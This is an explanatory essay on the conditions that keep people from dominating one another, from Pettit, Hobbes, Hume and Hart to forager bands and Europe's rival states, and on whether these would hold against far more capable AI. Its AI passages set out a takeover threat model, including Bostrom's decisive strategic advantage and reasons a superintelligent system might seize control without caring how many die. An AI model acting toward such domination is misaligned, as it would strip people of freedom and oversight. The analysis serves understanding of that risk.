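# What keeps people from dominating one another, and whether it would hold for AI far more capable than humans

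## The claim and where it comes from

People differ a good deal in strength, wealth and intelligence, yet most are not dominated by those who have the most. They trade, work and settle quarrels with others who could walk away. Philosophers and lawyers have long asked why, and in the past dozen years writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have joined them. One answer, parts of which go back to the seventeenth century, is that people's circumstances prevent domination more than their good nature does. People have roughly comparable abilities, depend on one another's different skills, hold many separate positions, set up institutions to check each other, and cannot coordinate instantly. If this answer is right, free cooperation depends on conditions that might not hold for machines, and AI systems far more capable than any person could remove several of them at once.

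The answer is not obviously right, because slavery, conquest and tyranny have all flourished among people of similar natural ability. The facts on that list therefore cannot be enough by themselves to prevent domination, and it matters what each one contributes.

### What counts as domination

The philosopher Philip Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, traces the word "domination" to the Latin *dominatio*, the relation between a Roman master and his slave. He bases the modern definition on interference. One agent interferes with another's choice by removing an option, penalizing it, lying about it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. An agent dominates someone when it has the power to interfere at will, whether or not it ever does. Pettit's example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about politics but lets the worker speak freely at election time.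 The employer still dominates the worker, because the worker can speak only with the employer's permission.

Domination means having the power to interfere in others' lives at will, whether or not one uses it. Mutual cooperation means working together because each side gains and each could refuse. For people to be free from domination, Pettit asks only that they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. They need not be perfectly safe, and he allows that the prospect of shame or ostracism may be enough to restrain a rich neighbour.

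Under this definition, an AI system would dominate people if nothing except its own goals held it back, even if it treated them kindly for ever. This applies even to a well-aligned system, meaning one whose goals closely match what the people it affects want. Philosophers in Pettit's camp accept the parallel conclusion about people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), they deny that self-control by the powerful even reduces domination.

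Marilyn Friedman, a critic discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, finds this view far too sweeping. A nurse could infect a wound instead of cleaning it, but it seems perverse to say that every nurse dominates every patient. Friedman would reserve the word "domination" for actual or attempted interference. Pettit's defenders can answer that the relevant power is the power to act without penalty. A nurse who harms a patient faces dismissal and prison. Those sanctions do not make the harm impossible, but they take away the nurse's power to inflict it at will. This answer seems sound, and it rightly emphasizes whatever penalizes interference.

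Keith Dowding raised a different difficulty, the "coalition problem". For any person, there is always some set of other people who could stop that person from doing something if they all joined in, which seems to imply that everyone is dominated all the time. Frank Lovett replies that it matters whether the group can coordinate. A class of students could drive their professor from the room, but no student has reason to expect the others to join, so the professor can ignore the possibility. A homeless man who walks into an expensive restaurant cannot ignore the diners, because each of them can count on the other diners and the staff to help throw him out. Lovett calls such a group a "latent team", meaning one that has solved the problem of acting together or is about to. Numbers give people power only when they can act together, whether to dominate others or to resist domination.

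### Five restraints

A restraint is any condition that makes domination hard. The explanation names five.

People have comparable capability when no person or group is so strong or able that the others together could not stop them. A very large man in a pub can throw out any one of the other drinkers, but he knows that four of them together can throw him out. A capability gap is how far one party's abilities exceed another's, and a wide enough gap would end this condition.

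People are also good at different things (diversity of capability), so anyone who wants to run a society needs many others. A hospital director cannot single-handedly give anaesthetics, repair the lifts and cook for four hundred patients. The people who do these jobs have leverage over the director, meaning the ability to withhold what another party needs or to harm that party.

Spread of positions means that people and groups hold separate offices, places, resources and views, so that no one controls them all. In a small town, one family may own the quarry while someone else edits the newspaper and the mayor is independent of both. A man who falls out with the quarry's owners can find other work and get his side printed. In a company town, where the employer also owns the houses and the shop, he may lose his home over the same quarrel.

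Checks and balances are rules that give separate bodies the power and the motive to stop one another. Somebody has to write them, whereas a spread of positions needs no planning. A sports club, for example, may require two signatures on every cheque. The second signatory can block a payment and has a reason to read what he signs, since the members will blame both officers if money goes missing. James Madison argued for the United States Constitution on similar grounds.

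Slow communication refers to the limits on how fast people can share information, persuade others and act together. A clique that wants to take over a residents' association has to phone members before the annual meeting. Each call takes time, some people say no, and somebody warns the chairman. This restraint is less dependable than the others because it also slows the chairman's supporters, who have to make calls of their own.

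### Hobbes, Hume and Hart

Comparable capability has the longest written history of the five. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes began his account of life without government with the claim that people are nearly equal. One man may be plainly stronger than another, but "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining others who face the same danger. Hobbes thought people were even more equal in mental ability, setting aside science, which few people possess. He argued, half-jokingly, that nearly everyone is content with his own share of wisdom, and that there is no better sign of an equal distribution.

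Hobbes argued that equality leads to war. People of equal ability have equal hope of getting what they want, so two who want the same thing become enemies. Because neither can trust the other to hold back, it is prudent for each to strike early and master as many people as he can, until no one left is powerful enough to endanger him. Comparable capability stops anyone from winning for long, but people still have reason to try. Hobbes's solution was a common power strong enough to overawe everybody. But a ruler whom nobody can check is a dominator by Pettit's definition, even if he makes people safer. Checks and balances are an attempt to keep the peace without such a ruler.

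Later in the book, Hobbes considered how many allies a person needs to be safe. He answered that the number depends on the enemy, and that the allies are enough when the enemy does not outnumber them so heavily that the outcome of a war is settled in advance. He added that a group of any size protects nobody if each member follows his own wants and beliefs.

A century later, David Hume considered what would happen without equality. In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagined a species that lived among humans and could reason, but was too weak in body and mind ever to resist us or make us feel the effects of its resentment. Hume argued that the laws of humanity would bind us to treat these creatures gently, but that justice would not restrain us. They could own nothing that we wanted, and our dealings with them would not be society but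 "absolute command on the one side, and servile obedience on the other".

Hume reached this conclusion from a general theory that justice exists because it is useful. People would not bother to invent property if nature supplied everything without limit, and they would not respect it in a shipwreck or a famine. Rules of justice are useful only between these extremes, and only among parties who can hurt or help one another. If one side loses nothing by taking whatever it likes, a rule against taking is of no use to that side and never arises. Annette Baier, in *Hume on Resentment*, points out that the weaker creatures are rational, so they can obey, hand over possessions and resent their position. But they have no part in settling the conventions from which rights and duties come. They are excluded because they lack leverage, even though they can understand the rules.

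Hume thought animals were plainly in the position his thought experiment describes. He also wrote that the great superiority of Europeans over American Indians had tempted the Europeans to imagine themselves in the same relation, and to throw off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". The Europeans therefore did not show the gentle treatment that was supposed to remain when justice fell away. This is only one case, and they had gold and land to gain, but it gives little reason to rely on the kindness of a much stronger party. Hume's example of women points the other way. Men acting together have always had the bodily force to keep women in subjection, he wrote, yet women are commonly able to "break the confederacy" and win a share of society's rights. He attributed this to charm. Another explanation is that the men were separate people, each with ties to particular women, and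 so could not stay united.

Hume also considers dependence, as well as strength. He imagines people who each have every faculty needed to survive and reproduce alone. Such solitary beings would be incapable of justice, he argues, because regard for others would serve no purpose for them. This is the reverse of diversity of capability, since people who need nothing from each other have no leverage over each other, even if they are equally strong.

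The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart brought the argument into modern jurisprudence in *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Hart asked what rules any society must have if its members want to survive, given a few facts about them: they are vulnerable, roughly equal, only partly altruistic, short of resources, and limited in foresight and strength of will. By rough equality he meant that no one acting alone can subdue the others for long, since even the strongest person has to sleep. Such people do better under rules of mutual restraint, however irksome, than under unrestrained aggression.

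Perhaps Hart's most useful addition is that equality also makes punishment possible. Courts and police can coerce a minority of wrongdoers because those who support the law are together stronger than those who break it. If some people were vastly more powerful, attempts to punish them would fail or do as much damage as the crimes. The weak would then submit to the strong on the best terms they could get. If there were several strong people, they might form rival centres of power that kept an uneasy peace and followed rules only on matters not worth a fight. Hart thought relations between states had looked much like this for centuries.

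Hobbes and Hart thus start from nearly the same fact but reach different conclusions because they disagree about how people can organise. Hart assumes that most people can see the benefit of forbearance and will voluntarily cooperate in coercing the few who cheat, while Hobbes assumes that nobody can count on such cooperation without a common power.

*Laws and Morals* also acknowledges that some men might have been immensely stronger than the rest and better able to do without sleep, with much to gain from aggression and little from compromise. Hart treated this as a fantasy about giants and pygmies and preferred the example of states. A sufficiently capable AI system, which needs no sleep, would fit his description more literally than any state does.

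Hart also argued that human societies must offer mutual forbearance to some of their members but need not offer it to all. Once enough people support a system of law, they can use its force to hold another group, even a larger one, in permanent inferiority. Whether they succeed depends on their means of coercion, their solidarity and discipline, and the other group's inability to organise. Hart's examples were slave-owning societies, Nazi Germany and South Africa.

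Dorothea Gädeke (2020), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, explains how one person can dominate another without any natural superiority. A slave may be stronger or cleverer than his owner, but the owner has a legal title and the people ready to enforce it. Similarly, a husband's strength becomes a means of domination where the law does not effectively punish his violence. Gädeke concludes that domination is always structural, a product of norms and practices that systematically empower some people and disempower others. On her view, a mugger with a gun in a park does not necessarily dominate his victim, because he may be relying only on the opportunity and not on any such norms or practices. Her account of slavery and marriage is convincing, but limiting the word "domination" to structural power would be a handicap in discussing AI. A machine might acquire power over people that no law or custom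 had given it, and Pettit's definition covers power from either source.

### How the argument reached AI

Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, applied the question to AI in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). "Superintelligence" means AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks. Bostrom called a lead so large that its holder could take control of the world a "decisive strategic advantage." He asked why a human group with such a lead might not use it. His closest historical example was the United States, which was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949.

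Bostrom found several reasons why people hold back from taking over. People seldom stake all they have on an even chance of doubling it. Organisations follow rules and habits instead of always looking for the best move. Leaders cannot be sure that they would win, and a takeover takes lives, uses up money and damages reputations. Conspirators also have to fear each other. If 60 people out of 100 can strip the other 40 of their rights, then 35 of the 60 can do the same to the remaining 25, and 20 of those 35 to the last 15. Even members of the 60 who foresee this have some reason to defend the existing rules. Bostrom thought that these restraints would work much less well on a superintelligent AI system. It might want unlimited resources, judge its chances more accurately and not care how many people died. If it were a single agent, it would also have no fellow conspirators to fear.

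Most of Bostrom's reasons concern the will of the stronger party. If Pettit is right, a state that could conquer the world but holds back out of caution already dominates everyone else, so these reasons only offer hope that a dominator will be lazy or cautious. Two other reasons describe actual restraints. The conspirators' fear of one another makes the power itself hard to assemble, and the losses a takeover would bring are a restraint where the intended victims can inflict them.

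Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, wrote in his essay "Balance of power" (December 2025) that distance and the difficulty of coordinating people once limited how much power anyone could gather, but now limit it less. For example, a king whose orders took three weeks to reach a province had to leave many decisions to the people who lived there. Buterin described limits that have already weakened, whereas Bostrom looked ahead to a machine that would escape them.

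### A rule with numbers

The following rule is an illustration made for this reference, and nobody has tested it against data. Out of *n* people, *k* act together to dominate the others. Each member of the group has strength *s*, and everybody else has strength 1. Of the others, a share *c* manage to act together in time. The group wins when

*k* × *s* > *c* × (*n* − *k*).

The left side is the group's combined strength and the right side is the strength of those who resist in time. Adding up strengths is crude, since it leaves out surprise, terrain and the advantage of defence, but it treats numbers, strength and coordination as separate factors.

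If *n* = 100 and *k* = 10, there are 90 others outside the group. Dividing the group's combined strength by 90 gives the share of those others that would fight the group to a draw.

| Strength of each group member (*s*) | Combined strength of the ten | What the other 90 need in order to win |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | more than a ninth acting together (11 people) |
| 3 | 30 | more than a third (31 people) |
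| 6 | 60 | more than two thirds (61 people) |
| 9 | 90 | all 90 only force a draw |
| 10 | 100 | even all 90 lose |

The ten can rule the ninety in two different ways. At *s* = 1 they have no advantage in ability, but they rule if fewer than ten of the ninety can act together, which is the situation of Hart's subject groups. Better organisation can remedy this. At *s* = 10 the ninety lose however well they organise, like Hume's weaker creatures. The threshold between the two cases is *s* = 9 with these numbers and (*n* − *k*)/*k* in general, so a larger ruling group needs a smaller advantage in ability.

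Each restraint affects particular quantities. Comparable capability keeps *s* close to 1. Diversity of capability lowers the effective *s* of any small group, since ten people without electricians, farmers or drivers cannot do much with the strength they have. They can recruit the missing specialists, but this raises *k*, and every recruit may later refuse an order. AI systems that could do the specialists' work would remove the need to recruit them. Spread of positions keeps *k* low, because people with separate interests are hard to enlist in one scheme. It also keeps *s* low, because no ten people control the arsenal, the bank and the broadcaster at once. Checks and balances raise *c* by putting some of the resisters in office beforehand, with the authority to act and a reason to do it.

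Slow communication lowers both *k* and *c*, so it can hinder resisters as well as dominators. Suppose that *s* = 1, that ten people are plotting, and that a fifth of the other 90 would normally act in time. The plot then fails, with 18 resisters against 10 plotters. Now suppose messages travel so slowly that only half of the 18 hear the news in time. If the plotters are just as scattered, the delay may halve their number too, and they still fail. If all ten are in one room, the delay doesn't reduce their number, and they win by ten to nine.

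## Forager bands that hold down would-be chiefs

Mobile foragers live by hunting and gathering and move camp several times a year. They are a good test of whether comparable capability keeps people from dominating one another, because they have few other restraints. They have no courts or constitution. Apart from the division of labour between men and women, almost any adult can do all the work needed to live, so there are hardly any specialists, such as smiths or clerks, whose support a would-be chief would need. Yet ethnographers who lived with such bands in the twentieth century often found that nobody could give an order and expect others to obey it.

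Poverty alone cannot explain why a strong man in a forager band does not behave like a strong male ape. People who carry everything they own cannot pile up the wealth that chiefs and kings use to buy support. But as the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes points out in *Hunting and the Evolution of Egalitarian Societies* (2000), other great apes have no wealth either, and the males of every one of those species form dominance hierarchies.

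### Followers who dominate their leaders

In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (1993), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm proposed that these bands have an inverted hierarchy, in which the ordinary members act together to dominate anyone who tries to dominate them. Boehm called this a "reverse dominance hierarchy", and the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks has since applied the idea to AI systems. Boehm thought that people generally want status and power, foragers included, and that a band stays equal only while the majority keeps watch. A lecturer at Southern Illinois University Edwardsville summarized the motive as wanting to dominate others if possible, but above all to avoid being dominated.

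The sanctions run from mild to severe. Suppose a successful hunter starts telling other people where to camp. They first gossip about him, which is fairly safe because he isn't there to hear it, and which lets each person find out whether the others resent him too. Then somebody mocks him to his face, and the others' laughter shows him that they agree. If he keeps giving orders, people ignore them, and he has no staff to enforce them. Next they may shun him, drive him out, or move camp without him. If he is violent and nothing else has worked, they may kill him. Boehm describes the whole community as a political coalition that watches over individuals and will use force if necessary. He counts assassination among the possible penalties in even the smallest band.

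Gossip matters more than its low rank on this list suggests. A bully can ignore ten people who each resent him in private, but once they learn through gossip that the others resent him too, they are close to being what Lovett calls a latent team.

Boehm based his argument on a survey of 48 small societies with a reputation for equality, including gardeners and herders as well as foragers. He collected reports of people deliberately checking a leader. The sanctions were usually easy to impose. People ignored a leader, disobeyed him on purpose or replaced him, and rarely punished him physically. But the survey cannot be used to estimate how often these sanctions fail, because a band that had failed to stop a bully would not have been included.

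In *Fiercely Egalitarian* (2025), Thomson, Lew-Levy and colleagues made a more systematic count, though of fewer peoples. They searched a large archive of ethnographies and found 666 relevant paragraphs on four African groups with no recent common ancestry: the Hadza of Tanzania, the Mbuti of the Congolese rainforest, the San of southern Africa and the Okiek of Kenya and Tanzania. They coded each paragraph for six kinds of practice that help keep people equal, and dropped 123 that mentioned none. The table shows their results for three of the six.

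| People | Paragraphs | Mention moving between camps | Mention sharing or gifts | Mention social pressure, from ridicule to exile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mbuti | 160 | 24% | 24% | 72% |
| Hadza | 33 | 48% | 30% | 48% |
| San | 307 | 30% | 36% | 45% |
| Okiek | 43 | 5% | 19% | 30% |

These figures are shares of what ethnographers wrote, so they partly reflect what the ethnographers found interesting, and the Hadza and Okiek samples are small. Still, the low figures for the Okiek fit the fact that Okiek families own rights to forest products and cannot leave a quarrel as easily as people in the other groups can.

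### Insulting the meat

The Ju/'hoansi, whom earlier writers called the !Kung, are a San people of the Kalahari Desert. In *Eating Christmas in the Kalahari*, Lee (1969) describes how he learned the way they deal with pride. After a year of fieldwork, he bought a 1,200-pound ox as a Christmas gift for about 150 people. He calculated that it would give each of them at least four pounds of meat. For the next ten days, visitors kept telling him that the animal was a bag of bones and that the feast would be miserable. When the butchers opened it on Christmas morning, they cut into fat about two inches thick, and everyone except Lee burst out laughing.

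Lee then learned that the Ju/'hoansi treat their own hunters the same way. A man who has killed a large animal sits quietly at his fire and waits for someone to ask about his day. He answers that he is no good at hunting and saw only something tiny. The next morning four or five people go with him to carry the meat home, and when they see the carcass they complain that he has dragged them out for nothing. The hunter has to agree. Then they butcher the animal, and the whole camp eats.

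A man named Tomazo said that a young man who kills a lot of meat comes to think of himself as a chief and of other people as his servants, and that one day his pride will lead him to kill someone. By insulting the meat, he explained, "we cool his heart and make him gentle." The Ju/'hoansi therefore use these insults before anyone has misbehaved, and aim them at the men whose skill might give them power over others. Other customs weaken the link between skill and power. Thomson and colleagues cite reports that the man who lent the arrow may decide who gets the meat, and that a hunter may stop for a while after a run of successful hunts so that others can get some attention.

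Sanctions can also be severe. An ethnographer who systematically asked the Ju/'hoansi about violence slowly gathered accounts of 22 killings, most of them decades old. In the best-known case, the community ambushed a man called /Twi in daylight after he had killed three people. The men shot him with poisoned arrows, and after he died, women and men stabbed his body with spears so that they all shared responsibility. The case supports Boehm because the group acted together, but it acted only after three deaths, so restraint can be slow even in a small community.

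Another limit is that people who could bring down their own best hunter had much less power over Lee, an outsider whose supplies they could not match. He was the only source of tobacco in a thousand square miles, and he sometimes cut off those who would not cooperate with him. People resented his presence but dreaded his leaving. An old man known for his fierceness warned that the thin ox might cause a fight, but added that he did not mean a fight with Lee, who was a white man. The mockery embarrassed Lee and taught him something about his manners, but he still controlled the tobacco.

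### Poisoned arrows

The Hadza live in the hills around Lake Eyasi in northern Tanzania, and in the past they moved camp every two to five weeks. They are more individualistic than the Ju/'hoansi, and the anthropologist James Woodburn, whose fieldwork Thomson and colleagues draw on, thought they had no procedure for making joint decisions. They therefore rely less on organised pressure than the Ju/'hoansi do. Woodburn explained their equality partly by their weapons, since every man owns a bow and poisoned arrows. In *Egalitarian Societies* (1982), he pointed out that someone with a grievance could shoot his enemy in his sleep or ambush him while he was hunting alone, and that nobody could protect himself against this. Hobbes had similarly argued that the weakest man could kill the strongest by secret plotting.

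Weapons and coalitions both offset a strong man's advantage. A very strong man beats almost everyone at wrestling, but an arrow with enough poison on it kills him whether the archer is strong or weak, so the bow brings people's effective strength closer together. A coalition leaves each person's strength unchanged but combines it with that of the others. Weapons also make coalitions easier to form, because three archers behind a bush run much less risk than three unarmed men attacking a powerful fighter. The unarmed men can expect him to injure at least one of them, so each would prefer that somebody else went first.

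Stibbard-Hawkes (2020), in *Egalitarianism and democratized access to lethal weaponry*, calls broad access to lethal weapons a neglected explanation for equality. McCall and Widerquist (2015), in *The Evolution of Equality*, use it to explain a weak form of egalitarianism, in which nobody can coerce the rest. They distinguish this from the strong form found among peoples like the Ju/'hoansi, who also suppress boasting and differences in wealth.

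However, universal access to weapons is not enough to prevent domination. The Datoga are herders who share territory with the Hadza, and Datoga men carry spears, yet their eldest sons inherit formal positions of leadership and some families are much richer than others. Weapons also don't stop a strong man from striking first, the danger that Hobbes saw in equality. The Hadza have had some fatal fights, but violence among them is rare, probably in part because anyone who feels threatened can walk to another camp and lose almost nothing.

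### Chimpanzees and the execution hypothesis

Male chimpanzees also form coalitions often, and two middling males can bring down a stronger one. Frans de Waal followed one such contest at Arnhem Zoo in the Netherlands and described it in *Chimpanzee Politics* (1982). A male named Luit displaced the old leader, Yeroen, who then helped a younger male, Nikkie, take the top rank from Luit. After Luit regained it, the other two attacked him one night in 1980, and he died of his injuries. When chimpanzees overthrow an alpha male, another takes his place, often one of the allies who removed him.

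Chimpanzees in a group are close enough in strength to count as comparably capable, yet they live under alpha males, probably because of two differences from humans. Chimpanzees have no weapons that kill from a distance, so attacking a strong male is dangerous. They also have no language, so they cannot discuss an absent bully, choose a time to attack him, or agree that none of them will take his place. A group stays without a ruler only if its members can stop each new candidate and share an understanding that they will.

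The primatologist Richard Wrangham argued in *The Goodness Paradox* (2019) that banding together against bullies changed human nature. He distinguishes reactive aggression, which is hot-tempered and immediate, from proactive aggression, which is planned. Once people had enough language to conspire, at least 300,000 years ago on his account, groups of men began to execute those who bullied the rest. Violent, hot-tempered men left fewer descendants, and over thousands of generations people became calmer. Wrangham calls this self-domestication because it resembles breeding animals for tameness.

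His evidence is partly anatomical. Compared with earlier humans, *Homo sapiens* has a smaller face and smaller differences between the sexes, much as dogs differ from wolves. Behaviour fits too, since Wrangham and two colleagues estimated that chimpanzees attack members of their own group at least a hundred times as often as people in small-scale societies do. The executions are the weak point, because nobody knows how common they were in the distant past. The changes in the skull may also have other causes, such as cooking and softer food.

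If Wrangham is right, circumstances helped to produce people's good nature, so the two are harder to separate than the previous section implies. But selection would not have removed proactive aggression, which planned domination relies on, because executioners need to be good at it. Wrangham also notes that men who could jointly kill a tyrant could jointly tyrannise everyone else. He uses the anthropologist Ernest Gellner's phrase "the tyranny of the cousins" for the power that groups of senior men held over younger men and women. The freedom of ordinary members then depends on whether they belong to the coalition or can at least escape it.

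### How equal were they?

Manvir Singh and Luke Glowacki (2022) challenged the assumption that people before farming normally lived in small, mobile and egalitarian bands. They pointed out that foragers in recent centuries have lived mostly on land that farmers did not want, and have traded with or worked for those farmers, so these foragers may be poor guides to the distant past. Richer environments supported foragers who settled down, formed hierarchies and cooperated on a large scale. Singh and Glowacki proposed a "diverse histories" model, in which such societies existed long before agriculture and were more common than anthropologists have thought.

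Thomson and colleagues found some support for this criticism. Before narrowing their study to Africa, they read 400 paragraphs about a worldwide sample of foragers and found more descriptions of hierarchy than of equality. They had searched under headings for status and social class, which may have biased the result toward hierarchy. Still, they chose the African peoples partly because they were among the most consistently egalitarian anywhere. McCall and Widerquist also object to treating the strong egalitarianism of some modern foragers as the original human condition.

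Boehm's account of human prehistory is therefore less secure than his account of how people restrain a bully. David Graeber and David Wengrow went further, doubting that "egalitarian society" had a clear meaning. Thomson and colleagues reply that similar practices turn up among separate peoples who could not have inherited them from a recent common ancestor. That is a fair answer about the practices, but it doesn't show how well they work or for whom.

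In *Egalitarianism is not Equality*, Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025) find that supposedly egalitarian societies are often unequal in seven areas: physical condition and skill, social connections, leadership, gender, age and knowledge, property, and reproduction. Of these, gender matters most for a theory that relies on weapons. Among the Hadza, bows belong to men, and initiated men reserve the best cuts of large game for themselves. Among the Agta of the Philippines, whom anthropologists also describe as egalitarian, parents commonly arrange marriages.

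*Politics, sexual and non-sexual, in egalitarian society* shows that anthropologists have argued for decades about whether men dominate women in these societies. Some of the evidence suggests they don't. Older Ju/'hoansi women are often the first to criticise someone in public, and Mbuti women have rituals in which they mock men. A larger share of meat also doesn't by itself give men the power to interfere in other people's lives. But when only men hold the most lethal weapons, those weapons make men similar in power to one another, while women have to depend on ridicule, allies and the chance to leave.

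A recent experiment tested whether the Hadza share because they value equality. Researchers gave 117 adults banana chips and let each person privately and anonymously move some between themselves and a campmate. Eurasia Review's *Egalitarianism Among Hunter-Gatherers* reports that only 40.9 per cent of those who began with more gave any away. According to Baylor University's *Hunter-Gatherer 'Egalitarianism' Is More Complicated Than We Thought*, the allocations became equal only when participants started with less and could take from the other person.

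This result counts against the view that foragers are naturally generous, but it fits Boehm's account. In a real camp, people who have less can see the surplus and demand a share of it. When the experimenters removed that pressure, most of the giving disappeared. Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden draw a similar conclusion and propose redefining an egalitarian society as one where circumstances let most individuals secure their own resources, status and autonomy. This definition is closer to freedom from domination than one based on equal shares, although "most" could still leave out a large minority.

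### Storable food and larger groups

A forager's protections against bullies all weaken when people settle down with property. A Hadza man who walks away from a camp leaves little behind, whereas an Okiek man would leave beehives and his family's rights to honey. The Okiek have no chiefs, but councils of elders and circumcised men make decisions for them, and control over access to honey helps make people conform. Ethnographers have also seen the change happen. When some !Kung groups stopped moving, they came to rely on stored food, and centralised leadership and differences in wealth followed. After the Lanoh of Malaysia resettled in larger communities in the late twentieth century, their elders began to assert more influence over younger men and women, saying this was necessary for unity and safety.

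Stored food can also attract supporters. A hunter with a dead giraffe has to share it before it rots, but a man who controls a storehouse can feed followers all year and choose whom to feed. Under the illustrative rule, he enlarges his own group without being any stronger than his neighbours, and his followers can guard him while he sleeps. Larger settlements also make resistance harder to organise, because gossip no longer reaches everyone and a critic cannot be sure that strangers will back him.

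Settling down does not always have this effect. The Tsimane of Bolivia grow crops and live in villages, yet they still make decisions by consensus and penalise people who put themselves above others. They farm at low intensity and mostly have rights to use land rather than own it, so families have less to hoard. But political influence among them has grown more unequal as they have become more involved in markets.

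Where food was plentiful and could be stored, foragers could lose their equality almost completely. The Calusa of south-west Florida lived mainly by fishing and kept live fish in large enclosures. Spanish expeditions in the sixteenth century found them ruled by a king who took tribute from other towns. On the north-west coast of North America, peoples who dried salmon for the winter had hereditary nobles and held slaves, many of them captives from raids on their neighbours. These captives lived among their captors' people, far from the kin who might have helped them.

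## Europe's rival states: balance at home, conquest abroad

A chief with a full storehouse could feed an army and use it to seize his neighbours' storehouses. In China this process repeatedly ended with one empire ruling the whole region, but in Europe it did so only once, under Rome. After Rome's western empire broke up in the fifth century, kings and emperors kept trying to conquer the continent, and other rulers kept stopping them. Europe is therefore a very large test of spreading power across separate positions, each of which was a state with its own army, treasury and censors.

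### Why Rome had no successor

The historian Walter Scheidel writes in *Escape from Rome* (2019) that Rome at its height governed more than 80 per cent of Europe's population, and that no later state governed more than about 20 per cent. He examines seven occasions on which a new empire might have formed, from the East Roman attempt to recover the western provinces in the sixth century to the wars of Napoleon. He argues that a small change in events would not have produced an empire on any of these occasions. Nobody can test that judgement directly, but some of his reasons apply to all seven. Rome had drafted its citizens at a rate that no European state matched until the French Revolution, and its navy had controlled the whole Mediterranean. Europe was also further than China from the main force of the steppe nomads, whose attacks Scheidel considers one of the chief causes of large empires.

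David Hume thought this division into small states favoured learning "by stopping the progress of authority as well as that of power", in an essay quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Hume on the Rise And Progress of the Arts And Sciences* (2022). He thought neighbours who traded but were jealous of each other would not accept each other's opinions on trust. His example was the physics of Descartes, which the French admired until foreigners exposed its weak points. In China, he thought, the authority of Confucius had spread easily across the empire, and nobody had the courage to resist it.

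The economic historian Joel Mokyr developed this idea in *A Culture of Growth* (2016). He argued that early modern Europe had many governments but a single community of scholars, who wrote to each other across borders. If one ruler banned a book, its author could have it printed in another state and still reach readers across Europe. The author could also move abroad, as Thomas Hobbes did in 1640, when he fled England for Paris because he feared Parliament. He wrote *Leviathan* there, but it offended the exiled English royalists and the French clergy, so he returned to London and submitted to the new government.

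Rulers had reasons to take in each other's dissenters, who brought skills and could embarrass a rival. When Louis XIV outlawed Protestant worship in France in 1685, he also forbade ordinary Protestants to leave. Well over 100,000 left anyway, many of them skilled craftsmen, and within weeks of the ban the ruler of Brandenburg offered them land and tax relief. Inventors could also take their skills to another ruler. A Hungarian gunfounder named Orban offered his services to the Byzantine emperor, who could not pay him enough. He then went to the Ottoman sultan, Mehmed II, and cast the great cannon that Mehmed used against Constantinople in 1453.

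A refugee still lives under the new ruler's power, so by Pettit's definition he has only changed masters. But if several rulers want him, he has some leverage over each of them. Most Europeans lacked even that, because few rulers competed for farm workers, and in much of eastern Europe the law bound peasants to their lord's estate. Division also meant frequent war. In Stanford News' *The absence of the Roman Empire fueled Western civilization, Stanford scholar says*, Scheidel himself says that imperial monopolies provided peace and stability, though they also tended to stifle experiment and dissent.

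### The fractured-land model

Jared Diamond argued in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) that mountains, forests and a ragged coastline divided Europe, while great rivers and plains made China easy to unite. Critics replied that China is far more mountainous than Europe. About a third of China's traditional farming area lies above 1,000 metres, compared with about 6 per cent of Europe.

To settle the matter, Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues (2023), in *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis*, built a computer model of states that grow by conquest. They divided the world's land into 65,641 hexagons, each about as large as a simple Bronze Age state could defend. In 1000 BCE every hexagon is an independent state. The model then runs for 500 rounds of five years each, up to 1500 CE. In each round a hexagon may come into conflict with a neighbour, and this is more likely where the farmland is good,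 because rich land is worth taking. If two different states own the hexagons, they go to war. The chance that state A wins is

*A* / (*A* + *B*) × 1 / (1 + *g*),

where *A* and *B* are the total farm output of the two states and *g* measures how difficult the ground and climate are. Suppose A has an output of 30 and B has 10. On easy ground (*g* = 0), A wins three times out of four and B wins once. In rugged mountains (*g* = 2), A wins only a quarter of the time and B one time in twelve, and the other two thirds of wars end in stalemate. The winner takes only the hexagon that the two states were fighting over. Border hexagons can also secede, especially from states with long frontiers. Wars across water are rarer, and a state can bring only a third of its overseas resources to them.

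The researchers ran the model 30 times, because chance affects every war. They measured unity by squaring each state's share of a region's land and adding the results, which gives 1 for a single empire and 0.2 for five equal states. China passed 0.5 after about 300 rounds, or around 500 CE, and came close to 1 by the end. Europe was still at about 0.2 in 1500. Its mountains separate several good farming regions of similar size, such as France, Spain and Italy. China's mountains are mostly in the south and west, leaving the large northern plain undivided, and whoever united that plain could usually overwhelm everyone else.

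Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues then removed parts of the explanation. When they made all land equally productive, the results hardly changed. When they instead removed every obstacle of terrain, climate and sea, China still united first, but a few centuries later an empire from eastern Europe conquered the west. The two regions united at a similar pace only when they made both changes at once. In another experiment, they began with the political map of 250 CE, when Rome still ruled much of Europe and China had split into three kingdoms, and added random crises that could break up a state. Rome never came back after a collapse, whereas China always reunited.

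The model contains no treaties, alliances or constitutions, so it supports the view that power can stay divided among states for centuries without anyone planning it. But the run without obstacles suggests that the division lasted because armies had trouble crossing mountains and seas, and technology can make those crossings easier. The model also did badly at first outside Eurasia, producing large states in tropical Africa and empires in Argentina and the eastern United States, where none existed. Correcting this required adding the effects of disease and the slow spread of maize. The model's success with Europe and China is therefore good evidence about those two regions but doesn't establish a general law.

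### Do states combine against the strongest?

European statesmen also formed alliances against powers that threatened to dominate the continent. In 1536 Francis I of France, a Catholic king, allied himself with the Muslim sultan Suleiman against the emperor Charles V, who ruled Spain, the Netherlands and much of Italy. Later coalitions fought Louis XIV and Napoleon. Many scholars of international relations concluded that states everywhere behave this way. In their theory, states that see one power becoming strong enough to control the rest will form alliances, build up their own forces and copy the leader's methods until they have stopped it. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz wrote that dominance by one state has led to balance "through all of the centuries we can contemplate".

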